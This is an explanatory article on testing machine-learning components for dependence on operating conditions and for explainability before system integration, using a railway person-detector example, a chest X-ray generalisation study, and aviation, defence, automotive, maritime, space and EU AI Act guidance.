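# Testing an AI component for environmental dependence and explainability before system integration

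## Why a learned component is first tested on its own

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. One example is the part of a self-driving car that finds stop signs in camera pictures. Its developers collected pictures, marked the signs in them, and ran a training program that adjusted a model until its answers agreed with the marks. Nobody wrote down what a stop sign looks like at dusk in the rain. A conventional component comes with a written functional specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that training examples take the place of that document for a learned component.

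A buyer therefore cannot look up how the component behaves in fog or why it reports a sign, and has to learn both from tests. The first tests come before integration, the step in which engineers join the component to the sensors, software, equipment and people it will operate with.

Operating conditions are the circumstances that shape the component's input, such as light, weather, site, the state of the sensor and the habits of users. For example, a lens may be smeared, or people in a village may cross the rails on foot. Environmental dependence is how much the component's performance changes when these conditions change. A detector that finds 99 signs in 100 at noon and 80 in 100 in heavy rain depends strongly on the weather, regardless of its average over the year.

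Developers design a component to work only in a stated set of operating conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system designed only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. A mountain road on a snowy night is outside that ODD.

An explanation describes what led the component to a particular output. For an image, it is often a map of the regions that most influenced the output. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A map highlighting the snow would have alerted an engineer to the problem. The snow was a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but that the component should not rely on.

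### The railway example

Suppose that a railway company wants to buy a camera component that detects people on the track ahead of a train. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The component processes pictures one at a time from a camera facing out through the windscreen, and a detection sets off an alarm in the cab. The company has two requirements. The component may miss at most 1% of the people on the track, and the driver must be able to see why it raised an alarm, for instance from a mark on the picture over the shape that set it off. The driver needs this because they will respond differently if the mark is on a plastic bag than if it is on a child's coat.

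The 1% limit on misses needs more detail before anyone can test it. Suppose the supplier runs the component on 10,000 pictures, each with one person on the track. In the 9,500 pictures taken in dry daylight, it misses 57 people (0.6%). In the other 500, taken on rainy nights, it misses 40 (8%). The overall miss rate is 0.97%, so the component passes despite missing 8% of people on rainy nights. If half of the pictures had come from rainy nights, the same component would have missed 4.3% and failed.

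*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through a close parallel, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The detector must find a sign on the car's planned path in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres, and must report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. The 80 metres is based on assumptions about the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road, so a train would need a much longer distance. The detector must also maintain its performance across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

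### Three levels of testing

Evaluators usually divide the work into testing the component alone, the integrated system, and the system in use. This division comes from *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023), by a group at the Virginia Tech National Security Institute.

At the component level, testers run the model on data that was not used in training and compare its outputs with the right answers. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study of tests for self-driving cars, likens this to unit testing in ordinary software, in which a programmer checks one piece of code by itself. Ordinary software has to pass every test case, but a learned component passes when its performance over the whole test set exceeds a threshold that an engineer has chosen, so the result depends heavily on the choice of test set and threshold. Chandrasekaran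 and colleagues also include explainability among the properties beyond correctness that testers should examine at this level. The railway company would run its model on stored pictures on a test computer, count the people it misses, and inspect the marks that the driver would see.

Engineers next build the integrated system by connecting the component to the train's own camera, computer and cab display, and they often change the model in the process. They may convert it to another software format, or quantize it, which means storing its internal numbers at lower precision so that it fits a small computer. Either step can alter the outputs, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that component-level results do not necessarily hold for the converted model. They cite an analysis of 304 deployment faults from developers' forums, of which 185 arose during conversion or integration.

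Once the system is in use, its operators watch for drift, which occurs when the incoming data gradually or suddenly departs from the training data. New floodlights at a station or a change in the colour of the track workers' jackets could cause it. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, researchers have studied tests of the component extensively and tests at the two later levels much less. The methods are therefore most mature for testing the component alone, but a good result there only qualifies the component for integration. *Mind the Gap!* reports, for example, that the average size of a driving model's prediction errors is a poor guide to its failures on the road.

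### What a separate test makes possible

On a running train, several conditions change at once. Rain brings a darker sky, drops on the lens and people under umbrellas, so a tester who records more misses on wet days cannot tell which of these caused them. When the component runs on a test computer, the tester can add rain to a set of pictures and change nothing else. Paterson and colleagues describe such a test for fog. The tester raises the amount of fog step by step until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compares that level with the worst fog expected in service. Their list of conditions has three or four levels for each of six factors, which gives 1,728 combinations. A test team can stage or synthesise many of these, but they would take years to occur on a railway line, and some never would.

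Faults are also easier to trace when a component is tested on its own. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied how hard this becomes after integration. They used a system that captions photographs with three learned components in a row: a detector that lists words for what is in the picture, a language model that builds sentences from those words, and a reranker that picks the best sentence. All three contributed to a caption that mentioned a blender where there was none. The detector had given "blender" a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence over others.

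To find out which component was worth repairing, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each component's output by hand, fed the corrections back into the system, and had other workers judge the new captions. Before these corrections, only 57.8% of 1,000 pictures had a satisfactory caption. Correcting the detector improved the system by 18%, correcting the language model by 3%, and correcting the reranker by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. A component test doesn't require tracing errors through the system this way, because the tester controls the input and knows the right answer, and a wrong output can only come from the component or the test itself.

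Early testing also gives testers access to the component's history. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, recommend that assessment begin before deployment, since many design decisions are hard to reconstruct from the finished system. While the developers still have the component, they can explain which pictures they discarded and how they scaled the rest.

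A defect found on the test computer probably also takes less work to correct, because the model has not yet been converted or integrated. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that when a defect appears during conversion or after integration, developers commonly go back and repair the original model. They then have to convert and connect it again. In a system with several learned components, practitioners may retest everything although only one part has changed, which the group calls inefficient. This argument rests on the order of the steps, and measurements of the work saved would make it stronger.

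### How the rest of a system can hide a weak component

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), a paper on neural networks in highly automated driving, distinguishes errors from failures. An error is a measurable malfunction of the network, such as a missed object, while a failure is a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason. Many errors never become failures because other parts of the vehicle compensate for them, so anyone who judges the network by the vehicle's behaviour will overrate it.

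Repetition is the simplest way for this to happen. A camera takes many pictures of the same object, so the software that acts on the detections has several chances to respond to it, as Paterson and colleagues note for stop signs. Suppose that the railway component misses a person in 30% of single pictures, thirty times the buyer's limit of 1%, and that the alarm needs only one detection in five successive pictures. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so the train as a whole appears to meet the 1% requirement.

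The assumption that the misses are independent is weak. Five pictures taken within half a second show the same person in the same fog, so whatever causes the first miss is likely to cause the other four. If the misses always come together, the system overlooks 30% of people. A trial in clear weather would give little warning of this. An attentive driver also hides the problem, because by day they see the person and brake, and nobody notices that the component detected nothing.

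Designers sometimes tune a later component to suppress the mistakes of an earlier one, and Nushi and colleagues point out that repairing the earlier one can then introduce new failures. Even without such tuning, a better component can produce a worse system. In one of their pictures, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting this made the caption worse, because the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as improbable and replaced it with a person. A project that discovers a weak component late therefore can't keep it, but replacing it may make the system worse.

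### A pneumonia detector and three hospital systems

Testing a component on its own can reveal a lot, but the usual version of that test can easily mislead, as a medical case shows. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks trained to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays worked at hospitals that had contributed no training data. The study used 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient network in Indiana. One network was trained on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The researchers kept each NIH and Mount Sinai patient's images within a single group (training, tuning or testing) and reserved all the Indiana images for testing the pneumonia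 networks.

The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Training images from | New images, same source | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
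| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

In three of the five comparisons, the outside score was significantly lower. Both exceptions involve Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate loss reliably. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the jointly trained network correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free X-rays from its own hospitals but only 23% of those from Indiana.

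The 0.931 is also odd because the same network scored lower on each hospital's images alone, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so knowing where an X-ray came from helps predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking the X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the images, and this ranking scored 0.861.

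A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for 99.95% of NIH and 99.98% of Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have helped much, since most regions of an NIH image were enough by themselves to identify the source. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated ward patients from emergency patients without a mistake. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one kind of image was stored with its colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

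This proves that the information was there, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues drew five new training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals, keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and 0.641 on patients from Indiana. As the hospital became a better predictor of the disease, the network's score rose at the hospitals it was trained on and fell in Indiana. A working clinic could not run this experiment, because it requires control over which patients the network learns from.

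The study is limited because the hospitals labelled their images by different methods, and Zech and colleagues could not determine everything that made the sites differ. Still, the controlled comparison makes it hard to attribute the result to chance or to harder cases in Indiana.

Later work found that the typical loss is smaller than this case might suggest, but it varies widely. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compared internal with external scores in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites another review, in which 80% of algorithms did worse on external data and 24% lost more than 10%. Performance can also fall over time. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*,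 a model's AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67 on a larger and more recent set of X-rays.

Models sometimes score higher on outside data than on internal data. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports AUCs 5 to 11% higher on external images and attributes the increase to the labels, because the human readers had agreed with one another more often on those images. A score from a new site thus depends on both the component's robustness and the test set's difficulty, and testers have to check the difficulty before they attribute a high score to robustness. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital, and a speech model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings. Testers could not have told from the internal scores which model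 would perform well elsewhere. Many developers still test only on internal data. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a review of 29 studies, only nine had tested their models on independent outside data.

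## When the checks are made in development and acceptance

The hospital studies tested finished models, after the developers had chosen the X-rays and labels, and these choices affected how the models scored elsewhere. A project that builds or buys a learned component can check such choices as it makes them. The work has eight stages: requirements, data, training, verification of the trained model, verification on the target hardware, integration, acceptance and use. Each stage has a check for environmental dependence and one for explainability, although at the start both only involve reading documents carefully.

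### From requirements to use

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the early stages in a concept paper that sets numbered objectives for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation. The paper starts with the requirements that the surrounding system places on the component, which cover safety, security, functions, operation and interfaces. The operational requirements include a separate runtime monitor that checks inputs or outputs during use and signals when the component leaves its tested conditions.

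To check the requirements for environmental dependence, EASA recommends that experts on the component and the system around it review the conditions in the ODD, their ranges and how they depend on one another. On the railway, a driver might point out that low sun and wet rails together produce a glare that neither produces alone. For explainability, the reviewers check whether the requirement can be tested. "The driver must understand the alarm" is too vague, but "Nine drivers in ten must name the object behind the alarm within two seconds" is testable (the numbers are illustrative). The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds a check on whether the test team could build a workable test programme. For example, a miss rate for snowy nights is testable in principle, but a line with two snowy nights a year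 will supply few pictures.

At the data stage, the supplier states where the pictures came from, who labelled them and by what rules, and how well they cover the ODD. The environmental check is a count of pictures for each condition. Where the count is low, EASA allows developers to alter existing pictures or add synthetic ones. Data cleaning also needs checking, because developers often remove outliers, and a picture blurred by snow can look like one. Deleting such pictures as faulty removes snow from the training data even though the ODD still includes it.

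Explainability at this stage means looking for shortcuts in the data before the model can learn them. If every night picture with a person in it comes from one station, the model could learn to treat that station's lamps as a sign of a person. The labellers can also outline the people in the pictures, so that testers can later compare the component's explanations with the outlines.

EASA also wants the training data, the validation data (which developers use to tune settings) and the test data to be independent of each other. It expects strict independence where a failure would be serious and may accept some overlap elsewhere. For the railway component, the supplier should keep all the pictures from a journey in the same set. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so splitting them between sets could mean testing the model on almost the same pictures it was trained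 on.

During training, developers compare miss rates across conditions each time they change the model. Suppose the railway component cannot get its miss rate down to 1% in heavy snow. EASA allows the component's ODD to be narrower than the whole system's operating conditions, so the supplier may exclude heavy snow. The train will still run in it, though, and needs another safeguard there. EASA calls a requirement that arises during development in this way a derived requirement. The applicant has to document that the requirement reached the people responsible for the system's safety assessment. Otherwise, the restriction might stay in the supplier's files while drivers continue to rely on the alarm in heavy snow.

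Training is also the last convenient time to choose how the component will be explained. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. A large neural network needs a post hoc explanation, which means that a separate method is used after training to explain an output. If a buyer decides after training that only an interpretable model is acceptable, the buyer will need a new component.

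Testers, ideally people who did not train the model, then verify it on the test data. They report the miss rate for each condition as well as the average, and they check whether the explanations correctly identify what determined the output.

The next verification takes place on the target hardware, in this example the small computer in the cab. Engineers convert the trained model into the inference model, which fits this hardware. The testers run the same pictures through both models and compare the outputs one by one. They also have to repeat the explanation tests, because a post hoc method may need internal values that the converted network may not provide, or more computing time than the cab computer has. If the supplier therefore calculates explanations from the original model, the driver sees explanations of a different model from the one on the train.

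At integration, the component receives pictures taken by the train's own camera through the windscreen. Engineers check whether vibration, dirt or the camera's automatic exposure creates conditions that the stored pictures lacked. They also check whether a driver can see the explanatory mark on the display in direct sunlight. At acceptance, the buyer compares all this evidence with the requirements and decides whether to accept the component and with what restrictions.

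Once the trains are running, the operator compares recorded pictures with the ODD to detect drift. Investigators can also use the recordings to reconstruct why the component failed to detect someone, provided the requirements included recording.

Companies name and sign the resulting documents in different ways. This is one workable arrangement for the railway example:

| Stage | Document | Who signs |
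|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Specification, including the ODD and what the driver must see | Railway's safety engineer and supplier's chief engineer |
| Data | Data report with sources, labelling rules and gaps by condition | Supplier's data lead |
| Training | Record of the model version, settings and data version | Supplier's development lead |
| Trained model | Verification report with miss rates by condition and explanation results | Supplier's test lead |
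| Target hardware | Comparison of the converted model with the original | Supplier's test lead and hardware engineer |
| Integration | System test report | Train builder's integration lead |
| Acceptance | Acceptance decision with restrictions on use | Railway's safety engineer |
| Use | Monitoring log and incident reports | Railway's operations manager |

### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers draw the development of a learned component as a W. The older diagram, for conventional systems, is a V. Its left arm shows engineers breaking the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems, then for software, and finally into code. Its right arm shows them testing in the opposite order, from pieces of code to the whole aircraft. Certification depends on the link between the two arms. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains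 that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each one.

Machine learning breaks this link at the bottom of the V. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that a machine produces the low-level design, which engineers cannot trace directly to functional needs. Nobody can say which requirement one of the millions of numbers inside a network serves, as a programmer can for a line of code.

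The W therefore adds a second V. The first V goes down from the requirements through the data to training, then up as testers verify the trained model on a development computer. The second goes down as engineers convert the model for the target hardware, then up as they verify the converted model there and check the result against the original requirements. During this last stage, someone independent of the developers also re-examines how they managed the data.

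Testers thus measure environmental dependence at least twice before integration, and the comparison is informative if they use the same pictures each time. Suppose that the trained railway model misses 6 of 1,000 people at dusk and the converted one misses 14 of the same 1,000. Because the pictures are the same, the conversion or the new hardware must have caused the extra misses. The supplier can then repair the conversion. But if the developers instead retrain the model until it does well on these pictures, the test data have become training data, and the next score will be too favourable. For this reason, a careful supplier keeps another set of pictures in reserve.

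### Aviation

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024. The paper covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which cooperates with a person and may act under human oversight. The railway alarm would be Level 1 if it were an aviation product. For many objectives, the paper also gives an "anticipated" means of compliance, which indicates the evidence EASA expects to accept. EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval.

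On 3 June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03, which it describes as the final concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap (EASA, 2026). The paper adds Level 3, advanced automation in which a person may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from written rules and logic. The comment period ended on 12 August 2026.

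EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules, publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. The Czech civil aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) describes the package as detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. The aviation news site AVweb reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual fields of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year.

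These texts explain what an applicant must show more fully than how to show it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for the ODD, but regulators have issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Two applicants could therefore satisfy the same objective with tests of very different severity. EASA has funded or run research to narrow this gap, including a project on whether data are complete and models robust. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also suggests questions that a regulator can ask now, including whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should not be used for.

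Industry has been writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, through a joint committee that SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019. The standard defines a machine learning constituent as a unit made up of the model or models, the data processing they need to run, and the hardware or software that implements them. This unit lies between ordinary system engineering and ordinary software engineering, both of which existing standards still cover. The boundary is useful for testing a component alone because it includes the steps that prepare the picture for the model. A supplier who tests only the model could overlook a fault in how the pictures are cropped or scaled.

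The draft that the committee presented in August 2025 covered only supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades airborne functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no safety effect, and the draft permitted nothing above level C. To determine the level, an applicant first carries out a functional hazard assessment, which analyzes what would happen if the function failed.

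The draft also excluded human factors. A component could meet all its objectives even if no pilot had tried to understand the component's explanations. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors, so an applicant who needs evidence on explanations for the crew will have to look outside the standard for now.

ED-324 was still an unpublished draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December 2026 on EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*. An older version of the page gave 31 December 2025, and the 2025 presentation gave June 2026. One cause of delay was a first ballot at SAE, which produced about 1,800 comments according to that presentation. The supporting material and worked use cases have target dates in June 2027, so early users will have to interpret the standard without them.

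### US defence

US defence agencies organise their tests by what surrounds the model. The February 2025 guidebook incorporates a four-part framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Testers first examine the model alone, then its integration into a system, and then how people work with that system (human-systems integration). Finally, typical users try the system under realistic conditions (operational testing).

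For the railway component, model testing would measure the miss rate in rain, fog and darkness on stored pictures. During systems integration, testers would check whether the train's camera and computer changed those rates. Testers could check an explanation's faithfulness on the model alone, but they would need to test its usefulness during human-systems integration, because drivers may trust a clear mark too much or ignore one that flickers. An operational test would then use ordinary drivers on an ordinary line, in whatever weather occurred.

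The guidebook is for government teams that conduct developmental testing, which accompanies and informs design. In it, the US Department of Defense explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in input can alter those outputs, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. Systems also change configuration quickly, so a result for one version may be of little use in assessing the next. The Department sees no special difficulty in carrying specifications over from component to system for AI that follows written rules, but it does not say the same of machine learning.

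The guidebook therefore recommends involving testers from the beginning and testing continuously, so that each result informs the next design, instead of holding a series of separate test events. This makes the four parts less sequential than they appear, so a team may return to model testing after an operational trial. It also creates work for the buyer, because continuous testing produces many results for many versions of the model, and somebody has to keep track of which results still apply. In a project with fixed gates, a signed report refers to only one version.

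### Vehicles, ships, spacecraft and medical imaging

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, on faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448, on hazards that arise when a function works as designed but performs too poorly for the situation. Carmakers start from hazards to the whole vehicle and derive from them the safety requirements for the AI element. For instance, they would set the limit on misses in fog according to what a miss could make the car do. They then use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and update the argument after the sale as new evidence arrives from the road.

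Bureau Veritas is a classification society, a company that inspects ships against technical rules. Its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), also known as NI692, covers the life of a machine learning system from its operational description to maintenance, but excludes its integration as a component into a larger system. It asks the provider to describe an operational envelope as well as an ODD. The envelope includes degraded states, where a fault or the weather has partly impaired the system but operation can continue without immediate risk. Beyond the envelope, automatic fail-safes or manual procedures take over. An environmental test based on these guidelines would look for the point at which performance becomes degraded and the later point at which the crew must stop using the system.

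European spacecraft projects have a handbook for machine learning but no finished standard. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), produced jointly by the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry, acknowledges that each project still has to define its own standards. It excludes software in Category A, the most critical class. For other functions it recommends a safety cage, an architecture that runs checks in parallel with the learned function to keep the system away from catastrophic states.

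The handbook also gives a rule of thumb for the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects that the model finds. ECSS rates values above 0.9 as very good and recommends discarding models below 0.8, but adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. For example, a railway component that never raised a false alarm but missed 18% of people would have an F1 score of about 0.90, while the buyer's limit for missed people is 1%.

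In medical imaging, a hospital usually buys a finished product that has already passed a regulator's review. The hospital cannot influence the training data, so its main opportunity to check the product is an acceptance test on its own patients' images. Staff can run the software on recent scans from each scanner and compare the results with the radiologists' reports before any result reaches a clinician. Such a test should catch a product like the jointly trained pneumonia network, which cleared far fewer healthy patients in Indiana than at its own hospitals. However, collecting enough positive cases is difficult. At a hospital where 1.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, as in the NIH collection, staff would need more than 3,300 X-rays to obtain 40 positive ones, and about that many positives proved too few in Indiana.

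### What the law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its heaviest technical duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes in this group safety components in transport and in products such as surgical robots. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them so that the supporting standards could be completed. As Mondaq (2026) reports, the new dates are:

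- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in critical infrastructure, education, employment or law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that already fall under EU product legislation.

The rules apply to a system that was in service before their start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives operators a reason to keep an old model, even when a retrained one would handle new conditions better.

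The Act applies directly to some products, including medical devices, toys and radio equipment. For motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail systems, it relies on each sector's own legislation to incorporate the AI requirements. EASA is doing this for aviation through NPA 2025-07, which it intends first for the aviation domains identified in Article 108 of the Act. The Omnibus has moved machinery into the same group, and the European Commission must adopt the corresponding rules by 2 August 2028. The company in the railway example should therefore expect its detailed duties to come from rail legislation.

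The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A function that only assists its user is no longer automatically high-risk if its failure creates no danger. A supplier seems to have a weak case for claiming this for a driver's alarm. The driver is still supposed to look ahead, but one who relies on the alarm may look less carefully, which creates danger if the alarm then fails to sound.

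Of the texts on learned components described here, only the AI Act is binding law, and its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal, so it is not binding. EASA's concept papers, the US guidebook, NI692 and the ECSS handbook are guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, and ED-324 will be too unless an authority or a contract requires it. Each sector's ordinary safety rules apply whether or not a product contains machine learning.

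Guidance can still become binding. EASA may bring its concept paper into a particular certification project through a certification review item, and a buyer can write any of these texts into a contract. Following a standard can also bring a legal advantage. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission has published the reference to the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026. Providers who apply it are presumed to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The standard concerns how a company organises its work, so a supplier could follow it and still have no agreed limit for misses in fog.

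### Early gates and late gates

With so little binding law, most buyers can decide for themselves where to stop a project and demand results. One such point can come early, before conversion. If the railway company's early test takes 5 working days, and finding a fault then saves 50 days compared with finding it on the train, the test saves time on average when it has more than a 10% chance of finding such a fault. The calculation leaves out the time for later tests because the company has to run them anyway. These numbers are illustrative, and a real project would have to estimate its own, but the early test is worth running unless the saving is quite small.

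The weakness of an early gate is that the approved model may differ from the one that enters service. Most of the deployment faults that Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite arose during conversion or integration, so a test of the original model could not have found them. However, that sample contained only deployment faults, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all faults appear late. An early test can find data gaps and shortcuts, which are already present in the trained model.

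A late check covers the version that will run, but by then the project has fewer ways to respond. Collecting a winter of snow images may take a year. A buyer under pressure to start service may prefer to accept a written restriction that drivers will then have to remember. Regulators have a similar problem, and EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants to avoid surprises during certification.

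The two gates are best used for different decisions. At the early gate, the buyer decides whether the component is worth integrating, and the supplier records the exact versions of the model, the data and the test pictures. At the late gate, testers repeat some of the same tests on the converted model, concentrating on conditions where the early result was close to the limit. If the component missed 0.9% of people in one condition against a limit of 1%, that condition needs a new measurement after even a minor change. For a condition with a miss rate of 0.1%, a smaller sample is probably enough. The supplier and buyer should agree in advance how much to repeat after later updates.

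Another reason to try explanations with users early is that the supplier can still change the explanation method or the model before conversion. A few drivers looking at stored pictures can show that a highlighted region does not help them tell a plastic bag from a child's coat. After integration, the display, the computer and the drivers' training all depend on the chosen method and model, and the company may end up teaching drivers to cope with an explanation they cannot use.

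## Describing the operating conditions and setting limits for each

At either gate, the buyer compares test results with limits, each of which applies under stated conditions. For the railway component, the two companies have to define "rain" as an amount of rain and "a dirty lens" as the share of the glass covered by dirt. They also have to choose which combinations of conditions to test and decide how many people the component must find in each combination before the result counts as evidence.

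### From the train's conditions to the component's

The description starts with the whole train. EASA's *Concept Paper* uses the term operational domain (OD) for the operating conditions of a complete system and ODD for those of the learned component inside it. Carmakers use ODD for the whole vehicle, so a buyer reading documents from both industries has to check which meaning is intended. EASA separates the two because engineers usually describe a system in less detail than its component needs. "All weather except storms" may be enough for a train's specification, but a supplier cannot use it to work out how many pictures of snow to collect.

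*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, by Friedrich Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives a procedure for getting from the OD to the ODD. Engineers first write down who will use the system, for what purpose and in which situations, including some outside its intended conditions. From these they compile a table under three headings: scenery (whatever stays in place), environment (weather and radio or satellite links) and dynamic elements (the system itself and everything else that moves). Each row contains a value or range and the word "include" or "exclude". Leaving out a condition, such as dirt on the lens, amounts to a claim that it does not affect the system, and somebody has to check that claim.

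The engineers then split the system into functions, identify those that a learned component performs, and decide which rows of the table matter to that component. A row may give a physical range the component must cover, such as the distance to a person, or it may affect how often certain inputs occur. For example, if passenger trains stop running at midnight, the camera will record fewer people on platforms after that, although no single picture shows the timetable. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that this classification depends on the developers' judgement.

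The remaining rows describe the world, but the component receives only pictures, so the engineers convert each row into something the sensor can register. Suppose an object one metre tall spans 100 pixels in the train's camera at a distance of 100 metres (all the railway numbers in this section are illustrative). An adult of 1.7 metres is then 170 pixels tall at 100 metres, 28 at 600 metres and 17 at 1,000 metres. A child of 1.1 metres is 18 pixels tall at 600 metres, about the same as the adult at 1,000 metres, but a specification in metres alone would put the two in different conditions.

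EASA suggests adding parameters for the state of the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes in a camera. Werner and colleagues recommend finding others by tracing the signal's path and listing whatever affects it. On the train, light travels from the person through air and rain, then through the windscreen and the lens. The windscreen is easy to forget, but it reflects the cab's lights at night.

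The component's table has two extra columns. One names the sensor that supplies each value, and the other gives the distribution, which is how often the developers expect each value to occur.

Werner and colleagues tried the procedure on PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of a collision and uses neural networks to store its advice compactly. The system's table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network for vertical advice needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its table instead covers differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction. Two aircraft close a gap of that size in 60 seconds if each moves toward the other at 5,000 feet a minute. The table for a second network, which gives horizontal advice, has 18 rows, though the paper's text gives the number as 16. An earlier ODD for the same task, from the research project MLEAP, had six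 ranges and did not specify the type of aircraft, so developers could have used only helicopter data without violating the ODD.

The DLR group judged that it fully met eight of the eleven requirements it had drawn from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. Some of the table entries would need work before anyone relied on them. In line with earlier research, the group assumed no error in satellite positions and a pilot reaction time of zero seconds. Real pilots take time to react, so they all fall outside the ODD. The distribution column is blank except for constants, because the group planned to complete it from the collected data. A developer who fills in the column this way can no longer use it to check whether the same data are realistic.

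The format also cannot express a condition that depends on another, although EASA expects such dependencies. If the railway allowed its component to work in fog only below 80 km/h, a table of separate ranges would permit fog at every speed. The engineers would have to write the speed limit for fog beside the table, where the test team could miss it.

The railway component's ODD might look like this after conversion:

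| Factor | Measured as | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Illuminance at the track, away from lamps | Day: above 500 lux; dusk: 5 to 500 lux; night: below 5 lux |
| Precipitation | Water per hour, with snow melted | Dry: below 0.5 mm; rain: 0.5 to 10 mm; snow: 0.5 to 3 mm |
| Distance | Metres, and pixel height of a 1.7-metre adult | Near: 50 to 200 m (340 to 85 pixels); middle: 200 to 600 m (85 to 28); far: 600 to 1,000 m (28 to 17) |
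| Lens | Share of the glass that dirt covers | Clean: below 2%; dirty: 2 to 15% |
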